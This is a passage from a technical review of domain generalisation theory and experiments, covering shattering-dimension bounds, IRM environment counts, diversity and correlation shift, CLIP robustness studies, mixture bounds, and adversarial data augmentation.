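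Dwork, Hu and Shao replace points with domains, and labels with success or failure. A class H shatters a set S of domains if for every subset E of S there is a classifier h_E in H with

$$\text{err}_D(h_E) < \tau - \alpha \;\text{ for } D \in E, \qquad \text{err}_D(h_E) > \tau \;\text{ for } D \in S \setminus E$$

The *domain shattering dimension*, g, is the size of the largest set of domains that H shatters. To shatter two hospitals, for instance, H must contain a classifier that works at both, one that works at neither, one that works only at the first, and one that works only at the second. When g is large, a classifier's success in some domains is weak evidence that it will succeed in others.

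The upper bound comes from a learner that picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over the training domains. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of domains in which this classifier's error exceeds τ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{g \log^2 k + \log(1/\delta)}{k}$$

The lower bound is of order (g + log(1/δ))/k, which nearly matches the upper bound. It applies to a slightly larger family of domains and a somewhat stricter error threshold. Ordinary ERM on the pooled data can fail here. If one classifier has an error of 0.3 in every domain, and another has an error of 0 in half of them and 0.5 in the rest, ERM picks the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25.

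A learner can need more than one domain even when the dimension is 1, because the required number also grows as γ and δ shrink. Suppose a learner must choose between two diagnostic rules. Both work at 90% of hospitals, but only one works with the unusual scanner used at the other 10%, and nobody knows in advance which rule that is. The dimension is at most 1, because shattering two domains takes four classifiers. A learner that sees only ordinary hospitals has to guess between the rules. With data from one random hospital, the chance of picking the wrong rule is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Getting that chance below 5% takes data from 22 hospitals.

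For a class with VC dimension d, g is at most of the order of d log(1/α), and for some classes and families it is that large. So any class that can learn from enough examples in one domain can also generalise across domains, given enough domains. The bound grows without limit as the margin α approaches zero. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, use no such margin in a related problem, where the classifier may output several possible labels and must include the right one often enough in each domain. They prove that without a margin, even linear classifiers can shatter arbitrarily many domains when there are two or more input features. A finite number of domains becomes sufficient if the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution whose covariance has the same shape in every domain.

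These results show what determines how many domains a learner needs, but they seldom give a number. Dwork, Hu and Shao note that the shattering dimension, like the VC dimension, is generally hard to compute.

### A bound for one source and one target

An older approach starts from a particular source S and target T and asks how different they are. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in a class H with VC dimension d satisfies

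$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H}(U_S, U_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda$$

The terms are:

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h), the classifier's error rates in the target and the source.
- d̂_HΔH, a measure of how differently the inputs are distributed. For any two classifiers in H, compare how often they disagree on a sample of source inputs, U_S, with how often they disagree on a sample of target inputs, U_T. The divergence is twice the largest gap over all pairs.
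- The square root, which allows for error in estimating the divergence from m unlabelled inputs per domain.
- λ, the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

Labelled source data are enough to estimate only ε_S(h). Estimating the divergence also requires unlabelled inputs from the target, and estimating λ requires target labels as well, because λ depends on whether any single classifier works in both domains. In the digit example, a classifier that predicts from colour has a source error of 15% whether or not colour is stable, so the source error does not show whether it is.

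Even with target inputs, the bound can be too loose to be useful. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain, the square-root term alone is 0.57, and it falls to 0.07 with a million inputs from each. If some pair of classifiers always disagrees on sketches and never on photographs, the divergence reaches its maximum of 2 and the bound exceeds 1. The bound then doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on photographs will work on sketches, though it still might.

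### How many environments invariant risk minimisation needs

The original guarantee for invariant risk minimisation (IRM) required many environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, find the exact number needed in a simple model. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, some invariant features whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment, and d_e "environmental" features whose average given the label varies between environments. All the features are normally distributed, and the learner observes a linear mixture of them. It has unlimited data from each of E environments and knows which environment each example came from.

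Under mild conditions, the best solution to IRM's objective uses only the invariant features if and only if the number of environments, E, is greater than the number of environmental features, d_e. With 100 environmental features, the learner needs at least 101 environments.

Several unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose two environmental features have the same amount of noise. Among examples labelled +1, they average 1 and 0.5 in the first environment, and 0.5 and 1 in the second. Each feature's average changes between environments, but their sum averages 1.5 in both, so the same classifier on the sum is best in both. In a third environment with averages of 1 and −1, the sum would average 0, revealing that it is unstable. Each environment adds one equation that a misleading combination has to satisfy, and the combination has d_e adjustable weights, one for each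 environmental feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when E, the number of training environments, is no greater than d_e, adding such a combination to the invariant features lowers the training error, so the objective favours including it.

If the observed data are a non-linear function of the features, having enough training environments no longer gives a guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and all features elsewhere. Its IRM penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, however, it behaves like ERM, and it is wrong almost every time if the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough. This proves that a bad solution can score well, but not that training would find it. Training environments that covered the whole range of environmental features would rule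 out this predictor, but we would then expect ERM to do just as well.

### What a single source can satisfy

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) give conditions for an even more demanding goal, a classifier that is optimal in every domain. As in IRM, this classifier consists of a representation of the input and a final classifier on top. They assume that causal features determine the label's probabilities, while spurious features are correlated with the label but don't influence it. The table lists their conditions and whether one source can meet them.

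| Condition | Role | Can one source meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| An input never fits two sets of causal features that imply different label probabilities | Assumption | Yes, since it depends on the task and not on the number of domains |
| The training data include every value of the causal features | Assumption | Yes, if the source is varied enough |
| The classifier is optimal in every training domain | Necessary | Yes, with enough data |
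| The representation keeps all the invariant information | Necessary | Yes, for example by discarding nothing |
| The representation is the same whenever the causal features are the same | Sufficient | Possibly, but the source does not show which features are causal |
| The training data include every combination of causal and spurious features | Sufficient | Yes, if the source is varied enough |
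| The classifier stays optimal under every change to the input that preserves the invariant features | Sufficient | Only if someone knows which changes those are |

Any one of the last three conditions guarantees success if the two assumptions hold and the classifier is optimal in every training domain. A single training domain can meet both necessary conditions, but they don't narrow the choice of classifier much. It is easier for a classifier to be optimal in one domain than in five at once, so more classifiers that would fail elsewhere remain. Vuong and colleagues add that nobody can verify the sufficient conditions with only a few training domains.

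The condition on combinations concerns the range of the data, not the number of sources. One hospital that sees every form of a disease on every type of scanner could satisfy it, while ten hospitals with the same scanner would not. The theorem does not cover the digit example, where the source contains every combination of shape and colour but still misleads the learner. Vuong and colleagues assume that, once the causal features are known, the rest of the input carries no further information about the label. When shape is the stable feature in the digit example, colour follows a noisy label, so it does carry further information and the best classifier for the source uses it.

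Methods that try to remove spurious features by discarding as much information as possible risk violating the necessary condition about keeping information. Vuong and colleagues trained on three PACS styles and tested on the fourth, penalising the amount of information the representation retained. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 hardly changed accuracy on photographs (97.7% to 97.5%), but reduced accuracy on sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%. They argue that the other styles contain many clues to the label, while sketches contain only a few of them. A representation that keeps only the clues it needs in training may therefore lose the ones that sketches contain.

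### Domains chosen by an adversary

The shattering dimension applies when domains are drawn at random. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, drop that assumption and let an adversary choose both the source domains and the target. Their motivating example is a diagnostic tool built with data from well-funded hospitals but intended for a rural population that supplied no data. No absolute guarantee is possible in this setting, because the adversary could choose sources that are identical to each other and quite unlike the target.

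They therefore define a guarantee that depends on the training sources. A benchmark set contains every classifier whose error is at most a threshold β on all k sources. On any target, the learner's error must be at most that of the worst classifier in this set, plus a small allowance ε. With one source, the set can be large. In the digit example, predicting from colour gives a source error of 15% and predicting from shape gives 25%, so both classifiers are in the set if β is 25%. For a target where colour matches the label only 10% of the time, the guarantee permits an error of 90%. Adding a source where colour predicts the label poorly would remove the colour classifier from the set and tighten the guarantee.

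Dwork and colleagues then ask how many labelled examples this takes. They assume that some classifier has an error of at most α, which is less than β, on every source. For the hardest classes of VC dimension d, the total over all k sources is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\; k\,\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big)$$

The proof of the lower bound uses a class in which one classifier does well on every source and each of the others fails on exactly one. The learner can rule out a bad classifier only by sampling the source where it fails, so it needs a substantial amount of data from every source. This holds even if the good classifier makes no errors on the target.

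The learner needs much less data if the benchmark set also includes classifiers that fail on up to a fraction γ of the sources. It can then take data from a random subset of the sources, which replaces the factor k with 1/γ. With 200 hospitals and γ = 0.05, the data requirement falls by a factor of about ten. However, the larger benchmark set weakens the guarantee, because its worst member may do worse on the target.

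Both formulas count labelled examples, not domains. Dwork and colleagues state that when domains arrive at random, the number of observed domains must still grow with the shattering dimension. In the worst case, adding a few labelled examples from the target leaves the requirement for source data unchanged, up to a constant factor, until the target sample is nearly large enough to learn from by itself, which takes about (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. A small target sample may still be useful in easier cases.

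### Cases in which one domain is enough

One domain can suffice in several situations, each of which depends on facts about the targets that source data alone cannot confirm.

One domain is enough in the simplest case, when the quantity being learned barely varies between domains. If t² in the hospital model is 0.0001 instead of 0.09, the expected squared error is 0.0102 with 100 observations from one hospital and 0.0101 with 100 spread over ten. Sampling noise makes up nearly all of the error in both cases, so more data from the same hospital would help almost as much as data from new ones.

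Dwork, Hu and Shao show that sampling one domain is also enough if every classifier under consideration has nearly the same error in every domain. Suppose that no classifier's error differs by more than α between any two domains. Then a classifier with an error of at most τ − α in the source has an error of at most τ in every target. The domains may look very different as long as this condition holds.

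In their other example, the labelling rule is the same in every domain and the inputs differ only moderately in frequency. Suppose all hospitals see the same kinds of patients, and each kind is between 0.8 and 1.25 times as common at any hospital as in a reference population. A classifier's error at one hospital is then at most 1.25², or about 1.56, times its error at another, so 2% in the source means at most about 3.1% elsewhere. Without a limit on how much the frequencies differ, the target error can be much higher. A classifier that fails on a kind of patient making up 1% of the source and half of the target could have an error of 1% in the source and 50% in the target. More data from the same source can help, because they include more of the rare patients and the labelling rule is the same in both places.

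A learner needs no training domains if all the classifiers it can choose from give the same answer on every input that occurs in the family of domains, because it then makes no difference which one it picks.

Finally, someone may already know which features transfer. The source domain is then needed only for learning how those features relate to the label, which ordinary training does well. For example, Lin and colleagues could restrict ERM to the stable feature of Colored MNIST because they knew how the dataset was made.

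## Heterogeneity within the training data: its kinds, benefits and limits

The number of domains is a rough measure of variety, since ten hospitals may all use the same scanner. Advice to collect "more diverse data" can also mean several things, each of which helps with a different problem. The table uses the New York taxi photographs as an example.

| What increases | Example | What it can improve |
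|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Another million photographs of the same streets | Estimates of what holds in New York |
| Variety of style | Night photographs, drawings, other cameras | Coverage of how a taxi can look in a picture |
| Variety of classes or content | More kinds of vehicle, in more settings | Coverage of objects and their combinations |
| Variation in the relation between inputs and labels | Districts where many taxis aren't yellow | Evidence about whether yellow paint is a reliable clue |

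Real datasets usually change in several of these ways at once. Adding photographs from London would increase the number of examples, bring in new streets and weather, and break the link between yellow paint and taxis. Finding out which change matters requires experiments that vary one and hold the others fixed.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

A model can fail in a new domain because it meets something it has never seen, or because a familiar feature no longer goes with the same label. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call the first problem *diversity shift* and the second *correlation shift*. They assume that every input has some invariant features. Write z for the remaining features, p for probabilities in the training domain and q for probabilities in the test domain. Let A be the set of values of z that occur in only one of the two domains, and B the set of values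 that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{A} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{B} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to values of z that are rare in either domain.

For coloured digits, z is the colour. Suppose half the digits are red and half green in both domains, and colour matches the label 85% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test. Every colour occurs in both domains, so the diversity shift is 0. For each colour, the probability of each of the two labels changes by 0.75, a total of 1.5, so the correlation shift is ½ × 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If every test digit were blue instead, the domains would have no colour in common, so the correlation shift would be 0 and the diversity shift 1.

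Nobody can list all the features of a natural photograph, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell the two domains apart and apply the formulas to the features it learns. They checked the method on Colored MNIST with a training correlation of 0.1. The estimated correlation shift was 0.67 when the test correlation was 0.9, 0.34 when it was 0.5, and zero when it was also 0.1. The method needs labelled examples from the test domain, so it can measure the shift in a benchmark, but someone who has only one source domain can't use it to anticipate a shift.

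By this measure, PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita involve mostly diversity shift, while Colored MNIST involves mostly correlation shift. Ye and colleagues also estimate appreciable correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, although the two look the same to a person. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the terms *diversity shift* and *correlation shift*, and describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

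Varied style and content are the natural remedy for diversity shift because they can bring the missing values of z into the training data. They don't reduce correlation shift if the new examples repeat the old correlation. A model that relies on colour needs training data in which colour and label are related differently. Pooling equal amounts of data in which colour matches the label 85% and 10% of the time gives a match rate of 47.5%. Colour is then nearly useless, and ERM will favour shape if it matches the label 75% of the time. If the pool contains a smaller share of the data with the 10% match rate, colour may still be the better predictor. The learner then needs environment labels, or side information that can replace them, to identify colour as unstable.

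Training algorithms also divide by type of shift. Ye and colleagues compared 15 of them with ERM on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift, and none beat ERM on both groups. IRM scored 60.2% on Colored MNIST against 29.9% for ERM, but it scored lower than ERM on a dataset of faces (85.4% against 87.2%) and on PACS (81.1% against 81.5%). Many of the differences are under a point, so they are weak evidence of which algorithm is best within each group. The large gain on Colored MNIST also comes from a test in which the researchers used the test domain to choose settings.

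### More examples or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the number of examples from the variety of content. Each of their images has two labelled properties, such as shape and colour, and each property has n possible values. In the training images, each value appears with k values of the other property, and the test images show the remaining pairs. With three shapes, three colours and k = 2, each shape appears in two colours during training and in the third during testing.

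They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch and used test data to pick the best version of each, which should have inflated their accuracy. But with n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy on the digits of Colored MNIST was still around 78% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. With k = 1, accuracy dropped by 60–80% across the datasets even with four times as many training images. The failure at k = 1 isn't surprising, because when each digit comes in only one colour, digit and colour are interchangeable in training, and no number of images can separate them.

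Accuracy on new combinations rose as training covered more of the possible combinations. It was at chance level when training included up to 10% of them, 60–80% when it included between a quarter and three quarters, and above 90% on most datasets beyond that. Networks trained on a large share of the combinations represented a red square as roughly the sum of a "red" part and a "square" part. Uselis and colleagues prove that if this additive structure is exact and the parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. But their own networks developed the structure only after training on most of the combinations. Large pretrained networks already have some of this structure. With two combinations per value, the best of them exceeded 90% accuracy on some properties in every dataset, though none was perfect across all properties and datasets.

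### CLIP and effective robustness

Most of the large experiments on variety use CLIP. Radford and colleagues trained the original CLIP models in 2021 on 400 million images with captions. Training moves the *embedding* of each image, a list of numbers that represents it, towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, the user embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the picture's. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it requires no further training on those classes.

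CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier models on variants of ImageNet. Comparing raw scores can mislead, though, because a model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the variants too. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, therefore used *effective robustness*, a measure that Taori and colleagues had proposed. It starts from a curve β, fitted to ordinary ImageNet models, that predicts accuracy on the shifted test set D₂ from accuracy on the standard test set D₁. The effective robustness of a new model f is how far it lies above the curve:

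$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{D_2}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{D_1}(f)\big)$$

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, while the original CLIP models lose about 6. At equal ImageNet accuracy, this difference gives CLIP an effective robustness of about 6 points.

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, captions in training, text prompts in testing, and the loss function. Earlier work had ruled out size, because training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. To test the role of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. CLIP models trained on these photographs and captions stayed close to the curve for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They also took 15 million other Flickr images and replaced the captions with class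 names found by simple text matching. A classifier trained on these, with no language model, had accuracy similar to CLIP's. They concluded that the more diverse training distribution accounted for nearly all of the robustness, but they didn't establish which aspect of it mattered.

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) then compared six sources of captioned images, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, a test set of household objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds.

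Mixing two sources of training images produced intermediate robustness instead of combining the sources' strengths. A model trained on 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from across the web, had an effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source. The result was also intermediate when all 30 million images were used, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Adding a source can therefore make a model less robust than training on the better source alone. This is a reason to choose the best source for a shift that is known in advance, but a mixture may still be preferable when the shift is unknown, because it gives an intermediate result on every shift.

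More varied content can also make CLIP less biased towards common classes. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that with the number of training images held fixed, CLIP's accuracy on a class depended less on how common the class was when the images within each class were more varied. Training on more classes than the test included also reduced this dependence. This robustness to unequal class frequencies may not carry over to new styles.

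### Training CLIP without drawings and paintings

CLIP's training data might help it recognise sketches because varied photographs teach it what a dog looks like in general, or just because the data contain sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these explanations in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had removed near-duplicates of test images from the training data and found that CLIP still generalised well. But this pruning left other sketches in the data, so it did not deal with domain contamination. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset, or about 11 million images, were drawings, paintings and other renditions.

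To build a training set free of renditions, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with about 200 million images from a de-duplicated version of LAION-400M. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture, since photographs keep fine detail while renditions have flat or simplified surfaces. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images a classifier accepted on validation data were correct. With these strict thresholds, the classifier for natural images found only 41% of the natural images in the validation set, and about 64% of the full collection was classed as ambiguous. The remaining images formed LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The team also removed images from the wrong domain from the ImageNet and DomainNet test sets.

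They then trained CLIP from scratch on datasets of equal size. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

| 57 million training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
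| Random sample of the 200 million | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions in the training data more than doubled accuracy on renditions and reduced accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point. Training on the random sample gave nearly the same accuracy on renditions, although only about 8–14% of its images were renditions, as estimated from the classifiers' output. The sample also included many ambiguous images, some of which combine photographic and drawn elements.

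Training on more natural images did not close the gap in accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models on between 4 and 57 million natural images and compared each with a model trained on a random sample of the same size. The natural-only models were about as accurate on natural test images, but on most sets of renditions they had only about 40% of the other models' accuracy. This ratio hardly changed as the training sets grew. It could change with billions of images, but there is no sign of that in these results.

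CLIP still learned something about renditions from photographs. Its accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, though a classifier with 98% precision could have let through around a million images that weren't natural. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A few sketches may therefore be more useful when added to a large set of photographs.

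### Other styles, or the target style itself

The LAION-Natural experiment shows what happens when the target style is missing, but not whether other unusual styles can take its place. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this by adding some or all of DomainNet's five non-photographic styles to a base of mostly natural images. They split DomainNet's classes into two groups and always tested on target-style pictures of the second group.

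The four set-ups differ in whether training includes the other styles and whether it includes target-style pictures of the first group of classes. A fifth model, whose training also included target-style pictures of the tested classes, shows the attainable accuracy. The datasets were all of comparable size. The results below are for sketches as the target style.

| Training data | Accuracy on sketches of the tested classes |
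|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% |
| Natural images and the four other styles | 30.1% |
| Natural images and sketches of the first group of classes | 19.2% |
| Natural images, the four other styles and sketches of the first group | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding the four other styles, without any added sketches, raised accuracy by 10.6 points, or 43% of the gap between the natural-only model and the model trained on sketches of the tested classes. This part of the gain comes from wider coverage, while the rest required training on sketches. Both gains are useful in practice, since a model trained on sketches can classify sketches. But only the gain from wider coverage gives any reason to expect good results on a style that nobody thought to collect.

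When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, some greatly improved accuracy on the target, while others had little effect or slightly reduced it. The overall pattern held with two other base datasets and with other image encoders. Ordinary classifiers trained without captions also benefited from more styles, although CLIP did better.

More surprisingly, sketches of the first group of classes slightly reduced accuracy on the second group. Kempf and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned a shortcut, associating sketches with the first group because every sketch in training showed one of those classes. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them. So partial coverage of a target domain can create a new spurious correlation, in this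 case between style and class. The result may also explain why CLIP did well in the earlier study that removed only near-duplicates, which left plenty of sketches of other things in the training data.

CLIP largely failed to generalise to unseen classes in Quickdraw, the domain of very simple line drawings. Even with all the other styles in training, it correctly classified 50.7% of quick drawings from classes it had seen in that style and 1.7% from classes it had not. Half of the added training captions named the style, which might have led CLIP to embed quick drawings apart from other images. With captions that never named the style, the final embeddings of quick drawings moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes was still only 0.7%.

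Kempf and colleagues therefore examined how the network reaches its final embedding. For each class and style, they identified the neurons with the most influence on the prediction and the strongest connections between them. The resulting "circuits" for quick drawings were less similar to those for other styles than the other styles' circuits were to one another (0.218 compared with 0.268 on one measure). Their explanation is that CLIP processes quick drawings separately, so what it learns about a class from photographs and paintings does not help it recognise a quick drawing of that class.

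A related comparison supports the same conclusion. Models trained on more styles used more of the same features for pictures of the same class in different styles. The overlap rose by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. This evidence is correlational and includes only one style on which the models failed badly. Forcing the network to share its circuits across styles and then measuring accuracy would be a stronger test.

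### When pretraining has already covered the target

Domain contamination makes benchmark results harder to interpret for any method that starts from a pretrained CLIP. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied methods that fine-tune CLIP on several source domains and test it on another. Accuracy on a test image was only weakly related to whether the pretraining data contained a similar image. *Alignment*, the similarity before fine-tuning between the image's embedding and that of its correct label, predicted accuracy much better. Fine-tuned models classified almost none of the least aligned images correctly and nearly all of the best aligned ones.

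Teterwak and colleagues then split five standard benchmarks into well-aligned and poorly aligned images. Recent methods did very well on the well-aligned images, sometimes better than a model trained on the target domain. Every method did badly on the poorly aligned images, where the newest were no better than a combination of older ones. So a good average on PACS or DomainNet can largely reflect what the model learned in pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) calls for harder tests for the same reason, since CLIP was probably trained on images from most existing test domains.

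### Variety in text and microscopy

In a similar experiment with language models, *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) trained small transformers on artificial text made from 100 "facts" and 10 "templates". A fact is a pair of tokens, and the model must recall the second when it sees the first. A template generates the surrounding text and fixes where the two tokens go. Each fact appeared in between 10% and 90% of the templates, and the test put facts into templates where they had never appeared during training.

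Every model eventually mastered the pairings of facts and templates in its training data, but variety could be essential for handling new pairings. For some kinds of template, models that had seen each fact in very few templates never learned to recall it in others, however long they trained. When the templates differed in their word statistics, long training on low-variety data even made the model worse at predicting the surrounding text. High variety also slowed the learning of facts, so an intermediate level was best for short training runs.

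At every level of variety, the network has parameter settings that generalise perfectly, so the failures came from training rather than from the network's size. Behnia and colleagues transferred the layers that convert tokens to and from internal vectors from a model trained on varied text to a new model. The rest of the new model could then learn to generalise from low-variety text. If real language models behave the same way, varied pretraining could make later training on a narrow source less risky. However, the text in these experiments contained only 100 facts and three other words, so it was much simpler than real language.

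*MicroCLIP* (2026) gives a more practical example, using a CLIP model for microscope images of cells. Training on all of the microscopy data instead of 25% raised accuracy on new compositions from 60.39% to 66.97%, but lowered it on new cell lines and on images from new sources. Balancing the compositions in the training data raised accuracy on new cell lines from 25.41% to 31.53%. Here more data and better balance helped with different shifts, and neither helped with all of them.

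### Mixtures and the convex hull

Suppose a model has an error of 3% on photographs and 10% on paintings. On a test set that is half photographs and half paintings, its expected error is 6.5%. In general, if the target domain T is a mixture of source domains S_i with weights α_i that add up to 1, the risk on it is the same mixture of the source risks:

$$R_T(f) = \sum_i \alpha_i R_{S_i}(f) \le \max_i R_{S_i}(f)$$

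The set of all such mixtures is the *convex hull* of the sources. A model that does well on every source also does well on every mixture in the hull, including those whose proportions did not occur in training.

The hull is smaller than it may sound. A mixture of photographs and paintings contains no cartoons, even if cartoons seem to lie between the two. Similarly, if colour matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in another, mixing them can give any rate between 80% and 90%, but not 10%.

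For targets outside the hull, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, give the bound

$$R_T(f) \le \sum_i \alpha_i R_{S_i}(f) + \delta + \epsilon + \text{(disagreement between labelling rules)}$$

Here δ is the distance from the target to the nearest mixture of sources, and ε is the largest distance between any two mixtures. Zhang and colleagues call a target out-of-distribution only if δ is greater than ε. More examples from the same sources can reduce the first term, but not δ or ε. Adding a source may reduce δ by making a mixture closer to the target possible. But a source very unlike the others also increases ε, so more variety doesn't always improve the bound.

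A model may still do well outside the hull, although the guarantee no longer applies. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to tell birds from cats in pictures that were upright or rotated by 60°, and tested them at angles from 30° to 150°. More training data steadily reduced the error at the smaller angles, even though no mixture of upright and 60° pictures contains one at 30°. At large angles, the error stayed high and did not fall steadily. With two photographic datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, more training data from one kept reducing the error on the other. The target's distance from the sources seems to matter more than whether it is strictly inside the hull.

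### When extra data first help and then hurt

When only a few examples from the target domain are available, one option is to add data from elsewhere. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) shows that a small amount of such data can reduce the error on the target, while a large amount from the same source increases it.

Their simplest example has one numerical input and two equally common classes. In the target domain, the classes have means −μ and μ, so the best threshold between them is 0. In the extra data, both means are higher by Δ. The learner pools n target examples with m extra ones and places the threshold halfway between the two class averages. If each class has variance 1, the expected squared error of the threshold is

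$$\Big(\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{n+m}$$

The first term is a bias, which grows as the extra data move the threshold away from 0. The second is sampling noise, which shrinks with every added example. With n = 10 and Δ = 0.4, the values are as follows.

| Extra examples | Squared bias | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 6 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.0850 |
| 10 | 0.0400 | 0.0500 | 0.0900 |
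| 30 | 0.0900 | 0.0250 | 0.1150 |
| 90 | 0.1296 | 0.0100 | 0.1396 |

Adding six extra examples helps, but adding thirty is worse than adding none. The turning point comes with fewer extra examples when Δ is larger, and if Δ is small enough, the extra data never becomes harmful.

De Silva and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. One test on PACS was to tell dogs, elephants and horses apart in photographs, with ten target photographs per class. As they added sketches to the training data, the error on photographs fell and then rose. The same happened when they added rotated pictures to upright ones, but only for large rotations. When they added ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10, where the shift is small, the error kept falling, though more slowly than it would have with more CIFAR-10 pictures. The harm also shrank or disappeared when they started with many target examples, since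 the extra data then made up less of the total.

Data augmentation, hyperparameter tuning and pretraining did not prevent the harm from adding examples from outside the target distribution when those examples were not identified. When they were identified, weighting them separately from the target examples in the loss, with suitable weights, made the error fall steadily as more were added. An environment label on each example is enough to apply such weights, but choosing them well still depends on how far the extra data are from the target.

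## Creating artificial variety from one source

When researchers can't collect data from a second domain, they usually alter the data from the first. They might recolour the New York taxis, blur the photographs or redraw them as cartoons, then train a model on the altered images with their original labels. Most single-source methods work this way and differ mainly in how they choose the alterations.

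The identification argument still applies when the data are altered, because the choice of alterations adds information that the source lacks. In the coloured digits example, colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. If we recolour every digit at random and keep its label, colour becomes useless and the best classifier predicts from shape. In a target domain where shape is stable and colour matches the label 10% of the time, accuracy rises from 10% to 75%. If colour is the stable feature and shape matches 10% of the time, accuracy falls from 85% to 10%. The source data are identical in both cases. Random recolouring adds the assumption that colour can change without changing the label, and it helps only where that is true.

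### Adversarial augmentation

A program can search for the alterations that the current model handles worst, rather than relying on ones picked by hand. This approach starts from the worst-case objective described earlier, which minimises the largest expected loss over all domains within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the source. The Wasserstein distance is the least average movement needed to make the examples of one distribution match the other. Volpi and colleagues (2018) measured this movement in the model's embedding space, so two images are close if the model represents them similarly.

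Nobody can search over all distributions within a fixed distance of the source, so these methods replace the limit ρ with a penalty of weight α on distance. Since the distance is a cost of moving individual examples, the search then splits into a separate one for each image x:

$$\phi_\alpha(\theta; x, y) = \sup_{x^+} \Big\{ \ell(\theta; x^+, y) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|z - z^+\|^2 \Big\}$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, and z and z⁺ are the embeddings of the original image and the altered image x⁺. Suppose the loss rises at a steady rate g as the embedding moves in some direction. Moving the embedding by δ changes the bracketed expression by gδ − αδ²/2. This change is largest at δ = g/α, so halving the penalty weight α doubles the distance the embedding moves.

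The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the model on the source.
2. Take a source image and work out how small changes to its pixels would affect the quantity in the bracket.
3. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeat for a few steps.
4. Store the result with the original label. Doing this for many images produces an artificial domain.
5. Train on the source and the artificial domain together, then generate the next domain from the enlarged dataset.

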